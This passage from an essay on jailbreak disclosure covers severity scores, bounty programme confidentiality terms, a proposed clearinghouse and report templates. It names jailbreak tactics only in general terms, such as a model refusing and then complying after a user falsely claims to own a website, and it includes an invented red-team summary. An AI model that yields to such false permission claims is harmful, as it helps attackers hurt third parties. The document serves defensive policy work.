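In Anthropic's draft, the discoverability score can drop to zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique private. Under the Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a technique scores zero if it requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. The Forum's approach seems better, because another attacker may find a technique that needs none of these even if the original reporter tells no one.

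Both scales measure capability gain against what attackers in general can already get. The Forum's example is a jailbreak for knocking websites offline, which adds little because criminals already sell that service. By this standard, the denial-of-service tool in Talos's logs might score zero, even though the man who built it understood little about programming and couldn't have made it without the model. According to the Forum, a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and the developer should deal with it through its usual policies and security ratings.

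An alternative score, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, ignores uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score out of 10 that depends on the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which a jailbreak works, and on the quality of the answers:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95. A perfect jailbreak that worked on every subject but only one of the ten models would score 6.65, even if that model were far more dangerous than the rest. The score is therefore a poor guide to danger, but the finder can still use the share of vendors affected to see how many companies to warn.

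### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

The confidentiality agreement for Anthropic's bounty programme on biological, chemical and similar weapons bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a participant whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model can't be sure of being allowed to warn the rival. The agreement may therefore keep a dangerous jailbreak secret from a company that could defend against it, as well as from attackers.

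Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Participants sign no confidentiality agreement, may report the jailbreak to other developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the programme followed the export controls. That is plausible, but the two kinds of finding also differ. A software flaw is much less useful to attackers once people install the patch, but instructions for a weapon stay dangerous even after the developer fixes the jailbreak that produced them.

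Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for security flaws, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't describe the technique that produced it. They also reject Google's reason, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's reason does have some support, since the UK AI Security Institute expected to find jailbreaks closely related to those OpenAI had just fixed in GPT-5.6. But if fixes take a long time, Google has more reason to want reports early.

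Developers may also have reasons to prefer not to know about dangers in their systems, since a written record of a reported danger could help someone sue them for negligence, and admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. They usually grade reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers and knows people at others, finds that companies dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for repairs.

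Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should protect full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.
- Developers should publish their grading criteria and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If managers overrule the expert, the override should appear in public statistics.
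- Programmes should run all year and cover more kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and on what works against them.

For the longer term, the two propose a clearinghouse. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments, and set a limited period of secrecy while developers fixed the flaw. The researcher could then publish and receive a developer-funded bounty. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that does not accept child abuse material, already sends reports into the centre's process.

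The clearinghouse would make it much harder for one company to suppress a finding. Many attackers would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks, so it should delete the prompts as soon as the developers no longer need them. It would also have to define what counts as a fix, because a software patch usually closes a particular hole, whereas a new classifier may block most versions of a jailbreak and miss some. A retest with prompts that the developer hasn't seen would be a better standard than the developer's own announcement.

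Developers already share some information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Such figures would be useful because the agreement would do very little if companies exchanged only two reports a year.

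### Publishing a method or withholding it

Publishing a test's findings can help developers repair their models, let the public hold developers to account, and allow other researchers to check the results. It can also give attackers a method they would otherwise have to find themselves.

FAR.AI's test gives some support to both sides. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the failures involved publicly documented techniques that other leading developers already defended against. So a public technique can remain useful to attackers while some developers don't defend against it. The developers with defenses may have learned of the techniques from publications, though they may instead have found them in their own tests.

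A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a jailbreak for every user at once, so publishing the jailbreak after the fix is safer than publishing a flaw in most software after a patch. Software users often take months to install a patch, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Developers of open-weight models can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so publishing a jailbreak for one of these models helps attackers indefinitely, although it helps them less if an uncensored version is already available.

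To hold a developer to account, the public needs to know that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it, but not the prompt itself. The MLCommons team failed to reproduce some published success rates, which is a good reason to let other researchers repeat tests, and they need the prompt to do so. A second vetted team can repeat a test in private, but restricting prompts to vetted teams shuts out students and small companies that might have built a better defence.

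Experts review everything the Frontier Model Forum publishes on AI and cyber threats for dangerous information, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. The review is reasonable, but an industry body should not decide whether to publish a result that embarrasses its members. It has more reason than an outside reviewer to treat such a result as dangerous.

Secrecy without a time limit can also fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that dissatisfied researchers sometimes publish anyway, to get attention or force a fix, and that malicious ones may sell a jailbreak if no legitimate programme pays well. Researchers on the Hacker News forum objected to the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's biology bounty, and one said signing such an agreement was a lot to ask.

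For most jailbreaks, the best compromise is to keep the weakness secret for a fixed period, then describe it publicly without the exact prompts or harmful answers. The period needs a deadline because a developer that controls the timing can delay disclosure indefinitely. If a severe jailbreak still has no fix by the deadline, the red team can disclose that it exists and how severe it is, without revealing even the class of technique.

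### What a report can say without becoming a recipe

A team can write a public report and a confidential one about the same finding.

| Part of the finding | Public report | Confidential report to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Class of tactic, such as a false claim of permission | Full conversations, apart from prompts held back for the retest |
| Test conditions | Model version, dates, safeguards in place, the testers' skill and budget | Account details and logs |
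| Result | Number of attempts and successes, time taken, first flag | The finished product or harmful answers, if the developer needs them |
| Severity | Score on each axis, date, tools used for comparison | Evidence for each score |
| Repair | Dates of the report and the fix, results of the retest | Suspected cause and suggested changes |

For the password thief in the invented plan, a public summary might read as follows (all the results and dates are invented):

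Six novices, each with four ordinary accounts, spent 132 hours trying to build a stand-in for a password-stealing kit. Two succeeded, and the safeguards flagged one of them four hours before he finished. Several times, the system refused a request but complied after a novice falsely claimed to own the website. The downloadable model couldn't build the kit alone. The developer received the findings on 3 June and changed its safeguards on 24 June. Of 20 prompts the team had held back, 14 worked before the change and 3 after. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 3%.

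An attacker who reads this learns that claiming ownership may help, which Talos and others have already reported. The company's customers learn that novices succeeded and that the fix took three weeks and was incomplete. If the technique were new and hard to find, the team should describe it more vaguely, for instance as a change in how the user presents the request.

Even a report that leaves out the attack methods can help attackers choose a target. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four named models from least to most secure, so a criminal can tell which one to attack first. But he could have found that out himself for very little money, whereas most customers and regulators couldn't have run the test at all. Publishing this ranking therefore seems to help the public much more than it helps attackers.

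A team unsure whether its draft reveals too much can test it. The team gives the draft to several people who know nothing about the project and asks them to get past a private copy of the unrepaired safeguards with a stand-in task. A second group with similar skills tries the same task without the draft. If the people with the draft succeed much sooner, the team should remove detail and try again with new readers.
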